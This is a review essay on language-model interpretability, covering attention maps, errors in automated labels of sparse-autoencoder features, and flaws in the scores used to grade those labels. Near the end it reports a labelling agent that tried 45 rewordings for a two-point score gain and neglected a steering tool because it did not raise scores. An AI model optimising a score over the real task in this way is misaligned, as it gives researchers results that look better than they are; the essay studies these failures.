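If an attention map shows strong attention from "Labradoodle" to "dog", a reader may conclude that the model has connected a breed with its species. This assumes that the activations at each position still represent the original word. Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Explain't*, set out to use such maps to study how language models represent abstraction, and found that the assumption fails. By the middle layers, the activations at a position had become a mixture drawn from several positions and were much less similar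 to the original word's embedding. The attention maps still looked linguistically structured when the team shuffled the embeddings, swapped positions or added noise.

This matches the pattern Adebayo and colleagues found in saliency maps, but the evidence is thinner. The paper gives no figures for the drop in similarity or for how structured the maps looked, and it has no blind readers like those in the BERT study.

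The other half of the paper does report numbers, though its text overstates the result of a control. The team trained predictors to guess properties of a word, such as "has fur", from its embedding, then repeated this with the properties shuffled. The text describes the shuffled scores as nearly the same as the originals, but the score fell from 0.25 to 0.10 on one standard list of properties and from 0.74 to 0.30 on another measure. Both shuffled scores are well above the 0.01 for fully random properties, so part of the original performance does come from the structure of the lists. However, more than half of it was lost when shuffling removed the properties' meaning.

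### Looking at the right comparison

Defenders of visual inspection can answer that people recognised many of these faults by looking, and that the mistake was to look at one picture by itself. A guided backpropagation map obviously resembles an edge detector's output once the two are side by side. Bolukbasi and colleagues saw the problem with neuron 221 by reading sentences, and Yona and Greenfeld used pictures of an espresso and a baboon in their reply.

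Visual inspection can also expose a bad control. The similarity score in the randomisation test gives maps of static a nearly perfect result, but anyone who saw them would reject them at once. Critics of uncontrolled inspection largely agree that it is useful. Leavitt and Morcos call intuition an indispensable first step, Geirhos and colleagues recommend feature visualizations for exploring but not for confirming, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* does not apply its demands to work meant to generate hypotheses.

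Even with the right comparison, visual inspection can miss a difference. Adebayo and colleagues also tested integrated gradients, which roughly multiplies each pixel's brightness by its gradient. After they randomised several blocks of layers, the bird was still visible and the map looked much like the original. But the rank correlation between the two maps, which compares the order of the pixels from most negative to most positive, had fallen to zero almost as soon as the randomisation began. About half of the pixels that had counted for the class now counted against it.

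The illusion comes from multiplying the gradients by the pixel values. Suppose two background pixels have a brightness of 0 and two pixels in a handwritten digit have 0.9 and 0.8. With random gradients of 0.5, −1, −0.7 and 0.4, the products are 0, 0, −0.63 and 0.32. The background is blank and the digit stands out, as would happen with almost any gradients. A viewer who attends to the shape sees no change, although the signs are now arbitrary. A rank correlation that ignored the signs also showed strong similarity, so a numerical measure was not enough unless someone had decided that the signs mattered.

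Other faults would never have shown up in a picture. Researchers found that visualizations take a different route through the network by correlating thousands of activations, layer by layer. In the BERT study, readers could see from the sentences that the patterns changed, but measuring how often people see patterns in random sets required blind annotation.

Once a researcher has designed a control, a program can apply it to every map or label, often with little extra computation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that several useful controls need at most one extra run of the model. Twenty randomised versions are enough for a basic significance test, since a result that beats all twenty has a p-value of 1/21, just under 0.05. The ease of running such controls favours automation, provided that the pipeline includes them.

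Passing a control doesn't establish an interpretation either. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) notes that even in causal experiments, several features can appear to influence the same behaviour, with no principled way to tell which is the cause. A control rules out only the alternative that someone thought to test. The Quora sentences gave no sign that neuron 221 would respond to dated events on Wikipedia. Bolukbasi and colleagues found this by checking their first interpretations on other data, where many no longer held.

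## Which labelling errors appear when someone reads the examples

Labels can also be wrong for reasons that have little to do with the choice of dataset. Parkhamchuk and Payne checked for such errors in the labels of the first 50 features in an SAE trained on layer 20 of Google's Gemma 2 2B. The labels came from Delphi, the open-source pipeline that Paulo and colleagues describe, with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 as the explainer. A person also labelled each feature for comparison.

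A good label had to account for most of the feature's activations, take no more than two short sentences, stay accurate on edge cases and weaker activations, have clear boundaries, and mention any clear effect on the model's output. Nineteen of the 50 labels (38%) failed. Seven were too broad or too narrow, seven described the inputs of features that are better described by their outputs, two were factually wrong, and three were unclear or too long.

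With only 50 labels, the 95% interval for the failure rate runs from roughly 26% to 52%. The rates for individual categories are even less certain. For example, seven failures in 50 are compatible with a true rate from 7% to 26%. The features also come from one layer of one small model, and a stronger explainer might have done better. If the three unreadable labels count as correct, the failure rate drops to 32%. However, three experts in the study by Kim and colleagues judged only 45% to 51% of features well explained, though they attributed most failures to noise in the features rather than to the explainer.

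### Errors in plain view

Delphi labelled feature 36 "short substrings", but the feature responds to tokens that end in "u". A reader who scans the coloured tokens can see the shared ending. Parkhamchuk and Payne note that current models have difficulty spotting patterns of characters from a few examples. This is probably because a language model receives each token as a single unit, not as a string of letters.

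The label for feature 6 named the preposition "on", but the feature responds to nouns related to television. The two often occur together, as in "on TV", so they are easy to confuse. The coloured tokens on the feature's page show which word the feature responds to. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent also corrected this label, so finding the error did not require a person.

The label for feature 44 used 89 words to list markers for days of the week and time ranges. Parkhamchuk and Payne's alternative was "temporal information in formal event announcements". A reader can spot the original label's wordiness without opening any examples. The shorter label is easier to test because it implies that the feature should respond less to weekdays in a personal letter than in an event announcement.

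Errors like these can spread because researchers use machine-written labels as data. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe a feature from its direction, treating labels from Neuronpedia as the correct answers. The best trained model's labels predicted activations slightly better than the Neuronpedia labels did (a correlation of 0.456 versus 0.433).

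### Further down the histogram

Labels written from top examples tend to miss weaker activations. According to Parkhamchuk and Payne, these make up more than 98% of all activations and look much noisier. Delphi labelled feature 1 "The phrase 'so far'", but the person who studied the same feature found it was also active on "thus far" and "to date".

Labels can also be too broad, as "video" would be for a feature that responds to recorded evidence. The agent tested this natural guess by writing sentences about music videos, which did not activate the feature. A person can run the same test by typing sentences into the feature's page, but has to think of music videos first.

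How far down the histogram a label should reach is debatable. The weakest activations of the Arabic feature in Bricken and colleagues' study were mostly on text that was not Arabic, yet "Arabic script" is still the most useful name for it. A label that covers every activation needs qualifications that make it harder to apply, which may be partly why the experts' labels scored below Delphi's. A person who reads the weaker activations can decide which of them the label should cover, but an explainer shown only the strongest examples cannot make that choice.

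### Features better described by their output

Feature 11 in the review predicts that the next token will relate to applications. Delphi does not examine the words a feature promotes, so it described patterns in the preceding text instead. About 15% of the features Parkhamchuk and Payne looked at were output-centric like this one.

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance. Amplifying it made the model write more about war. Someone might label the feature "business competition" after seeing only the inputs, or "war" after seeing only the outputs. The inputs and outputs together suggest that it promotes the idea of war in social and business settings, as in "trade war", "bidding war" and "culture war".

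A program can list a feature's promoted words without running the model on any text. It computes

w = W · LayerNorm(v)

where v is the feature's direction, LayerNorm is the rescaling that the model applies to its final activations, and W is the table that turns those activations into a score for each token. The highest entries in w are the promoted words. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also tried a more direct method. They held the feature at a high value while the model read 32 random passages, and recorded which tokens' scores changed most.

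They then tested whether a feature's label matches what the feature does. They amplified the feature while the model continued openings such as "I think", and did the same with two random features. A judge model received the label and the three sets of text, and had to pick the set that matched the label. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

The team ran this test on Gemma 2 features from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. The judge picked correctly for 49.2% of labels based on top examples, 56.5% of those based on promoted words, and 54.9% of those based on the measured changes. Labels based on top examples did best on the other test, predicting which inputs activate the feature. Labels that drew on both kinds of evidence beat the best single method by 6% to 10% on both tests.

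The advantage of promoted words did not extend to residual-stream features in GPT-2 small. There, labels based on promoted words scored 42.8% on the steering test and labels based on top examples scored 44.1%, a difference well within the margin of error. Even for Gemma 2, the judge picked the wrong set for more than 40% of labels, so promoted words are far from a complete description of a feature's effect.

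Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 features, using labels that had passed both tests. In 41% of cases the labels were similar. In 23% they described different aspects that made sense together, and in another 23% the promoted words gave a more general concept than the examples did. In 13% they had no clear relation. One feature's top examples suggested "references to political events and milestones", and someone reading only those examples would have had no reason to doubt that label. But the feature's promoted words were about days, weeks and weekends.

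The words a feature promotes can also mislead. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes a feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 that detects the word "primary" in the input. Its top five promoted words are all versions of "primary", which suggests that it makes the model write that word. A moderate boost did not have that effect, and a strong one made the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". Only steering distinguishes this feature from one in layer 22 that promotes "hair", whose list looks equally convincing. The layer 22 feature did what its list suggests. With a suitable boost, the model continued "She saw" with a girl in the crowd whose hair was a mess.

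Arad and colleagues gave each feature two scores. The input score is the share of the feature's most active tokens that are also among the 20 words it promotes most. The output score measures how much amplifying the feature raises the rank and probability of those words. The "primary" feature scored 0.82 on input and almost zero on output, while the "hair" feature scored zero on input and 0.81 on output. Among 100 random features per layer, few scored high on both.

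Features in the first half of the model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, and the pattern reversed in the last third. Layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, is in that last third, so the seven output-centric failures in the 50-feature review may overstate how common this error is in earlier layers.

Some features have no top examples. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 Gemma 2 features marked as dead in Neuronpedia's data, meaning that no text in its collection had activated them. The team wrote new inputs using the words each feature promotes or suppresses, and these activated 62% of the dead features on the residual stream and 9% of those on MLP outputs. Most of the successful inputs were only a start-of-text marker and one other token. These features can therefore activate, but they may not do much in ordinary text.

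### Matching text that leaves the feature inactive

A better label would fix most of the errors above, but not low sensitivity, which is a fault in the feature itself. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) defines a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it activates on texts similar to its activating examples. When sensitivity is low, the feature stays inactive on many inputs that fit even a perfect description of those examples.

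To measure sensitivity, the team collected 15 short excerpts that activated a feature, including ten top examples. They asked GPT-4.1-mini to write ten new texts with the same properties, then counted how many activated the feature. They left labels out of the request because, in early trials, adding a machine-written label had made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. After reading some of these texts, the team suspected that the labels were sometimes too general.

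In an SAE with a million features, the team tested 1,347 whose labels had an automated score of at least 0.9. Only 82 of these (6%) activated on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 (2%) on a fifth or fewer. These figures do not support Parkhamchuk and Payne, who cite the study as showing that most interpretable features have poor sensitivity.

The true rate could still be higher than 6%, because Tian and colleagues excluded rare features and features that often stopped responding to shortened versions of their examples, leaving only 2,061 of the 10,000 they had sampled. Sensitivity was also lower in larger SAEs, averaging between 0.92 and 0.94 in those with about 65,000 features and between 0.85 and 0.87 in those with a million.

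To check whether the generated texts that failed to activate a feature were simply poor imitations, the team showed annotators the feature's examples beside one further text, without saying where that text came from. The annotators rated 79% of the failed texts "indistinguishable" from the examples, against 83% of texts that did activate the feature. They rated only one of the 62 failed texts "unrelated". The study confirms that the features have gaps and shows that careful readers cannot see these gaps by comparing texts, so they have to run the model.

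Testing a feature with a few typed sentences will expose only the worst cases. If the feature's sensitivity is 0.5, three sentences that fit its label have an 88% chance of including at least one that fails to activate it. At a sensitivity of 0.9, the chance is 27%, and even ten sentences raise it only to 65%.

### Exceptions that belong to another feature

Some of these gaps have a known cause. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes feature 6510 in an SAE for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. It is active on most tokens that begin with S, so "starts with S" looks like the right label, but the feature is inactive on "short". Feature 1085 is active on that token instead, and it responds to "short", "SHORT" and other variants of the word.

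This happens because SAE training penalises total activation. Suppose the direction for "starts with S" is (1, 0) and the direction for everything else about the word "short" is (0, 1). The layer's activations on "short" are then (1, 1). Two features can rebuild this pair with an activation of 1 each, for a total of 2. If the "short" feature points along (0.71, 0.71) instead, it can rebuild the pair alone with an activation of about 1.41. Training favours the lower total, so the SAE learns to keep the general "starts with S" feature inactive whenever the specific "short" feature is active. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, because the "short" feature has absorbed part of the "starts with S" direction.

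The same problem also appeared in a small simulation with four known concepts. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one concept occurred only alongside a second, more general one, the SAE's feature for the general concept stayed inactive wherever the specific concept was present.

The team also checked that feature 1085 carries the information about spelling. They gave Gemma a prompt asking for the first letter of "short" and measured how much each feature contributed to the model's preference for S. Feature 1085 had by far the largest effect. When they removed only the part of the feature that points in the "starts with S" direction, that effect disappeared. This part is small, but feature 1085 is about five times as active on "short" as feature 6510 usually is on S words, which compensates for the part's small size.

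Absorption occurred in every SAE that Chanin and colleagues tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in SAEs that were wider or had fewer active features per token. Their measure probably undercounts absorption, because it only includes cases where the general feature is completely inactive and a single other feature dominates. All the evidence comes from features for a word's first letter, but the argument from the sparsity penalty applies to any broad concept that contains a narrower one. For instance, a feature for harmful requests might be inactive on one kind of harmful request that has its own feature. A researcher who relied on the broad feature to detect harmful requests would miss those cases.

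Reading feature 6510's own examples would not reveal that "short" is an exception. The top examples all begin with S, and "short" is not among the weaker ones because the feature does not activate on it at all. A reader has to try the word, notice that the feature is inactive and then find out which other feature is active there. The two features' labels, "starts with S" and "short", would both look sensible throughout.

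Comparing two features can also show that nothing is wrong. In another SAE, Chanin and colleagues found one feature for tokens that begin with a lowercase "l" and one for tokens that begin with a capital "L". The division is obvious when the top examples are side by side, but labelling both features "starts with L" would hide it.

McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, measured how often features share a label, using 722 features from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M that experts had labelled by hand. The experts used only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared theirs with at least one other. "Plural nouns" alone covered 101 features. The experts' notes show that these features differed. Some were active in algebra or scientific writing, some in several languages, and some predicted "are" or "were".

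People wrote these labels using detailed displays of each feature, so human labellers make this error too. It arises when anyone labels features one at a time, because a label such as "plural nouns" can be true of every feature it is given to. McCann expects machines to give different features the same label at least as often, but did not test any machine labels.

The 82.1% figure somewhat overstates the problem. The collection concentrates on grammar, and its 101 features are spread over 18 layers and two models, so recording each feature's location is enough to tell many of them apart. Location does not help with the ten features labelled "she", which all come from the same part of the same layer. To tell those apart, a reader needs texts that activate one but not another.

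### What top examples leave out

The table matches each error with the evidence that would reveal it.

| Error | Example | Where a reader can see it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong pattern | Tokens ending in "u", labelled "short substrings" | Top examples |
| Wrong word | Television nouns, credited to "on" | Top examples, with active tokens coloured |
| Unreadable label | 89 words on days and times | The label itself |
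| Label too narrow | "So far", without "thus far" or "to date" | Weaker activations |
| Label too broad | "Video", for a feature about recorded evidence | New texts |
| Missed effect on output | "Business competition", without "war" | Promoted words, then steering |
| Low sensitivity | Feature inactive on texts that match its examples | New texts |
| Absorption | "Starts with S", inactive on "short" | Two features side by side |
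| Shared label | 101 features labelled "plural nouns" | Two features side by side |

A person who read only the top examples would probably have caught a minority of the 19 failures in the 50-feature review. Someone who sees only what the explainer received may well write the same label. The two factual errors are visible in the top examples, and the three unreadable labels are obvious without them. Catching the other 14 mostly requires checking weaker activations, new texts or promoted words, although a label much broader than its top examples might stand out.

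People do not always outperform automated judges, even with the right evidence. Gur-Arieh and colleagues asked six graduate students to rate how well labels for 100 features described the features' effects on generated text. Labels based on promoted words still did better than labels based on top examples, but by less than the team expected. The team suspects that people find it hard to notice small shifts spread over many texts. In a separate test, the judge model was better than three graduate students at identifying which set of texts came from amplifying the feature.

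## Whether explanation scores register those errors

A wrong label does little harm if it gets a low score, because a pipeline can then discard it or pass it to a person. But the common scores register some errors much better than others. A label that is too broad can get a perfect score, and in one comparison the labels that experts wrote most carefully scored worst.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

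A simulation score is the correlation between the activations that the scorer predicts from a label, one for each token, and the true ones:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²)

Here aᵢ is the true activation on token i, pᵢ is the predicted activation, and ā and p̄ are their averages over all tokens in all the texts. Suppose the true activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 8 and 4, and the scorer predicts 0, 0, 10 and 10. Then r = 60/√(44 × 100), or about 0.90. Predictions of 0, 0, 1 and 1 would give the same r, because r does not depend on the scale of the predictions.

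In detection, the scorer instead answers yes or no to whether each text activates the feature. In the version that EleutherAI described in 2024, the scorer judges 50 texts that activate the feature, five from each tenth of its activation range, and 20 random texts that do not. In fuzzing, the scorer judges whether the marked tokens in each text are the ones that activate the feature. The usual score for both is balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of correct items that the scorer accepts and the share of incorrect items that it rejects, so a scorer that always answers yes gets 0.5.

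Suppose the invented feature for "until" in instructions is inactive on nearly all other uses of the word, and 30 of the 50 activating texts are recipes. The label "the word 'until' in cooking recipes" then fits 60% of the activating texts and none of the random ones, so its balanced accuracy is 0.8. The label "the word 'until'" fits all 50. It also fits many texts where the feature is inactive, but 20 short random texts probably don't include any of those, so its balanced accuracy is 1.

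Detection can therefore show that a label is too narrow if the activating texts come from the whole range, but random texts seldom show that a label is too broad. EleutherAI acknowledged this, calling random counterexamples "a weak signal for precision". Random texts miss the error when the cases a broad label wrongly includes are rare. By contrast, "on", the wrong label for the feature that responds to television nouns, should score badly because the word "on" is common in random texts.

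### The "pets" neuron

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates the problem with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. An imaginary neuron is active on the dogs and the cat, so the right label is "pet". The table compares four labels by recall, precision and overlap. Overlap is the number of pictures that both fit the label and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one.

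| Label | Recall | Precision | Overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For a neuron that responds to pets, "animal" scores as well as "pet" on recall, and "dog" and "cat" score as well as "pet" on precision. Only overlap singles out the right label. Visual inspection has the same weakness. Perhaps the most common way to check a label is to show people a neuron's top examples and ask whether the label fits them. Oikarinen and colleagues prove that this measures only recall, so a person who checks "animal" against photographs of dogs and cats will approve it.

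The team turned the example into two tests for any metric. Both start from a correct label and the list of inputs that fit it. The missing-labels test randomly removes half of the list to imitate a label that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds random inputs until the list is twice as long, to imitate a label that is too broad. A good metric should give a lower score in both cases. A metric passed only if its score fell by more than 0.001 for over 90% of units, both in real networks and in simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly.

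Only five of the 18 metrics passed: ordinary correlation, cosine similarity, overlap, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) and AUPRC (which summarises precision and recall over all thresholds). Balanced accuracy failed the extra-labels test because its score fell noticeably for only 54% of real units.

When a score fails to register these errors, the cause is usually that the neuron is rarely active. Suppose a neuron is active on 10 of 10,000 inputs and the correct label fits exactly those 10. The extra-labels test makes the label also fit 10 inactive inputs. Precision drops from 1 to 0.5 and correlation drops from 1 to 0.71, but balanced accuracy only drops to 0.9995 because the label is still correct on 9,980 of the 9,990 inactive inputs. SAE features are designed to be rarely active, so this is the normal case for them.

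Correlation is also the formula behind simulation scores, but it passed only when the test inputs were a uniform random sample. Simulation scoring usually takes half of its texts from the top examples and half at random. With that mixture, the score fell in the extra-labels test for only 60% of real units. On neurons whose true function the team knew, such as the output units of a classifier, ordinary correlation ranked right labels above wrong ones better than any other metric, with a score of 0.88 out of 1. With the mixed sample, its score fell to 0.66.

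Pipelines can't simply switch to uniform sampling. The "dashboard" feature described earlier is active on 0.003% of tokens, so a random sample of 10,000 tokens would include one that activates it less than a third of the time. A language model would have to read a lot of text to score the label of a feature this rare.

### An audit of the best labels

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) were the first to audit the labels that OpenAI had published for GPT-2 XL. They took a random sample of 300 from the pipeline's highest-rated labels, those with a simulation score of at least 0.8. They counted about 1,700 such labels, somewhat more than OpenAI had announced.

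For each label, the team asked GPT-3.5 for 20 words or phrases that fit it, put each one in a sentence, and checked whether the neuron was active there. They also searched a large body of text for tokens that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether those tokens fit the label. People checked the resulting sentences and found more than 95% valid.

The labels had an average precision of 0.64 and recall of 0.50, so the neurons were inactive on about a third of the words that fit their labels, and half of the activations did not fit the labels. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of a label's precision and recall, averaged 0.56. A neuron labeled "reflexive pronouns related to people or entities" was active in "They blamed themselves for the failure" but not on "herself" in a sentence about preparing for an interview. A neuron labeled "color-related words" was inactive on "magenta".

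The F1 scores had a correlation of −0.1 with the original simulation scores, so among these labels a higher simulation score didn't indicate a better label. But all 300 labels had simulation scores between 0.8 and 1, and even a useful score may not distinguish labels within such a narrow range. The result therefore doesn't show that a label with a score of 0.9 is no better than one with 0.2. The labels also did far better than labels picked at random, whose F1 score was 0. The audit counted any activation above zero, which penalizes a label that accurately describes only strong activations.

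Huang and colleagues explain how such labels could score so well with an invented neuron that is active only on "2000" but has the label "years 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's test used ten texts. Five were top examples, which all contain "2000", and the label predicts those correctly. The other five were random. The mistake shows up only if one of them happens to contain "2001". If p is the share of texts that contain it, the chance of that is

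1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

If "2001" appears in one text out of 1,000, the chance of catching the error is about 0.5%. Otherwise, a label that is wrong about half of its content can get a perfect score. Huang and colleagues' own test would catch the error because it starts from the label, so half of its sentences would contain "2001". Oikarinen and colleagues explain the audit's results the same way, since a sample rich in top examples makes correlation behave like recall.

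The audit also tested the neurons' effect on the model's output, which simulation does not measure. For a label about years, the team could use the prompt "The year after Y is", replace the neuron's activation with its value for a different year, and see whether the answer changed to match. They found no evidence that the neurons had the effects their labels implied. When Bills and colleagues published the labels, they warned that their method described only correlations with the input, and that even high-scoring labels might do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text.

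### High scores for random networks

A label can be accurate but give no information about what a model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of control that exposed flaws in some saliency maps. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. Some versions were fully randomized, some kept the trained word embeddings, and some were the original models before training.

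The team then ran the usual pipeline on 100 features from each SAE, with Llama 3.1 70B as explainer and scorer. They measured fuzzing by AUROC, the chance that the scorer ranks a correctly marked text above an incorrectly marked one. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped at every layer they tested.

In a further control, the team replaced each token's embedding with new random noise every time the token occurred, so no feature could respond consistently to a word such as "until". Scores fell almost to chance, which shows that the pipeline gives high scores only when features respond to something consistent. A random network with fixed embeddings has such features because "until" always enters it as the same list of numbers, and random layers preserve much of the difference between words.

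Heap and colleagues did find a measurement that separated the trained networks from the random ones. For each feature, they added up the activation on each distinct token in its top examples and computed the entropy of the totals, which measures how evenly the activation is spread across tokens. A feature active on a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if features become more abstract. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not rise in later layers.

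High entropy is not itself a sign of quality, since the noise control had high entropy throughout, but entropy helps explain why the average scores look the same for trained and random networks. Most features of the random networks seem to respond to one or a few specific tokens, so a label such as "the word 'until'" is true and easy to write and score. A researcher who read the top examples from both networks side by side would probably notice the missing abstractions.

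The result does not hold for every model. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that automated scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. Heap and colleagues saw a similar gap in their smallest models, where random versions scored relatively low. The gap narrowed as the models grew, and the researchers don't know why.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) randomised the SAE instead of the model, fixing either the directions of its features or their activation patterns at random values. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and did about as well on two other standard tests. In a separate experiment on artificial data with known features, three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data.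 A pipeline could accurately label the features of such an SAE without any score showing that most of the true features were missing.

### Passing the test without the label

A score should depend on the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, tested how well simple rules could do without the label. In the fuzzing tests that Neuronpedia stores for GPT-2 small features, correctly marked texts had 1.9 marks on average and incorrectly marked ones had 3.6. The program caused this difference by accident, because it marked only tokens with at least 30% of the text's peak activation in correct texts but counted every active token to set the number of marks for incorrect ones.

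A rule that only counts marks can exploit this. Across 1,001 stored tests, it achieved a balanced accuracy of 0.969, while language models given the labels achieved 0.838. The rule requires knowledge of how many marks the incorrect texts contain, but a version without that count still scored 0.905.

The language models do not seem to have relied on the marks in this way. When Chen rebuilt the tests so that the marks no longer revealed the answers, the score of Llama 3.1 70B, one of the original scorers, changed by only 0.001. Chen also found no proof that published rankings of features or SAEs are wrong. There is still reason to distrust the level of a score such as 0.84, because a rule that ignores the label gets 0.97 on the same items.

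OpenAI's simulation tests have a related weakness. For each of 400 neurons, Chen predicted an activation of 1 on every token of the five top texts and 0 on every token of the rest. These predictions had an average correlation of 0.227 with the true activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions from the labels. The comparison was unfair to GPT-4, which did not know which texts were the top ones. But it shows how high a prediction can score by identifying the right texts, without any information about which words in them matter. A label that captures the general subject of the top texts can raise the score in the same way, even if it is vague about what activates the neuron.

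Better test items can fix much of this. Chen cut new passages at random positions, so that the peak activation could fall anywhere, and used a commercial model called Jev to score labels on them. The average correlation was 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones, and most of the 0.331 came from picking out the right tokens within a passage. Scores can therefore reflect a label's content, and a shuffled-label control can confirm that they do with little extra work.

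Scores are also unstable. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) measured how well repeated scores agreed when the texts came from a different source or new examples were drawn. The agreement statistic is 1 for identical results, and values below 0.5 conventionally count as poor. Every value for simulation, detection and fuzzing was below 0.5 in both models studied. When new examples were drawn, the values for simulation were −0.02 and −0.05, which amounts to no agreement. A cutoff at 0.8 will not reliably sort good labels from bad if the same label can score 0.9 in one run and 0.5 in the next.

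### Why experts scored below the pipeline

Parkhamchuk and Payne, who found 19 of 50 labels faulty, also compared the scores of three sets of labels for 27 features. Delphi generated one set, their agent generated another, and interpretability experts wrote the third, using Neuronpedia to test their own prompts and steer the model. The comparison used detection and fuzzing scores, plus an embedding score that measures how similar a label is to the texts that activate the feature.

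| Labels | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |

The experts had the best score on only one feature, possibly because they wrote worse labels. A label should let its reader predict what a feature will do, and one that a language model can barely use may not help a person much either. One expert described a feature as responding to grammatical words in nonstandard uses, and the scorer's answers from that label were worse than guessing, at 30.5% for detection. Parkhamchuk and Payne found the label accurate when they tested it by hand, but they had also set the criteria for the experts' labels, and they report no blind test with other readers. The scores also have independent support from the 81-feature check by Paulo and colleagues,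 in which detection and fuzzing agreed fairly well with people's ratings.

The other interpretation is that the scorer gives labels lower scores for being complete. Delphi's label for feature 1, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection, while the expert's label, which also covered "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%. Every text that fits Delphi's label also fits the expert's. If the scorer had applied both labels correctly, the expert's could have scored lower only because of texts that contain "thus far" or "to date" but don't activate the feature. Ordinary texts seldom contain either phrase, so the 38-point gap is hard to explain unless the scorer misapplied the expert's label.

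Feature 11, the output-centric feature, predicts a word about applications. The expert's label named that effect and scored 55% on detection, while Delphi's label described the preceding text and scored 85.5%. In detection, the scorer judges which texts activate the feature, so to use the expert's label it has to work out where another language model would expect a word about applications. EleutherAI found the same problem in 2024 with a feature that promotes "she" and "her", and concluded that such labels need to be tested against the feature's effect on the output.

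The embedding scores also weakly support this interpretation. The experts came within two points of the other methods on that measure, and fell behind only where a language model had to apply the label as a rule. That model was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a stronger one might handle qualifications better. However, the embedding score may be too coarse to distinguish the labels.

For features 1 and 11, the evidence suggests that the problem lies with the scorer, but it does not establish that the experts' labels were better in general. Testing this would require giving both sets of labels to readers who don't know their source and asking them to predict activations, including weak ones, on new texts.

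Whichever interpretation is right, the score influenced the agent's labels. On one feature, the agent tried 45 rewordings in a row to gain two percentage points, without running another experiment. It had a steering tool for finding output-centric features but rarely used it, because the results did not raise detection or fuzzing scores. As Parkhamchuk and Payne revised its instructions, its labels came to resemble Delphi's. A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring label beat both the agent and Delphi.

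Scores also depended on how closely a feature was tied to a single token. The best of the three labels averaged 91.6% for features where one token accounted for at least half of the activation, and 76.7% for features where no token accounted for as much as a tenth. Each group had only five features, but the pattern fits the results from random networks, which also scored well on single-token features. A researcher who keeps only high-scoring labels may therefore lose the abstract features first.

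### When the answer key is wrong

Some pipelines compare a new label with a stored one instead of with activations. In part of their evaluation, Li and colleagues had a judge model rate how closely their trained explainer's labels for Llama 3.1 8B matched those on Neuronpedia. They then reread 100 outputs that the judge had scored 0.

Only 27.7% of the cases were plain errors by the explainer. In 43.5%, the stored label was wrong or too vague. In another 11%, the judge treated a small difference in wording as a failure. The remaining 18% concerned features that are active on fewer than one token in 100,000, which left too few examples to work from. Li and colleagues count these as explainer errors too, though excusable ones, so the explainer was at fault in a little under half of the cases.

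One feature is active on phrases such as "rather than" and "not". Neuronpedia's label was "technical terms and phrases related to computational or algorithmic processes", while the explainer correctly described the feature as "phrases that indicate comparisons or contrasts in ideas or concepts". The judge was given only the two labels and scored the explainer's 0, although anyone who read the examples could see that it was the better one.

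The team reread only outputs that disagreed completely with the stored labels. Bad stored labels are bound to be common among those, so the 43.5% is not an error rate for Neuronpedia as a whole. If the explainer had learned to repeat a typical Neuronpedia mistake, the judge would have given the output full marks, and the team would not have reread it.

### Separate measures for separate errors

A single score cannot show whether a label is too broad, too narrow or wrong about the feature's effect. *FADE* (Puri, Jain et al., 2025) uses four measures instead. All except faithfulness compare the feature's activations on texts that fit the label with its activations on texts that don't.

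| Measure | Test | What a low value can mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clarity | A model writes texts from the label. Do they activate the feature more than random texts do? | The label is too broad, too vague or wrong |
| Responsiveness | Do existing texts that fit the label activate the feature more than those that don't? | The label does not match the feature |
| Purity | Do the texts with the strongest activations fit the label? | The feature also responds to something else |
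| Faithfulness | Does changing the feature's activation make the model write about the concept? | The concept is not the feature's effect |

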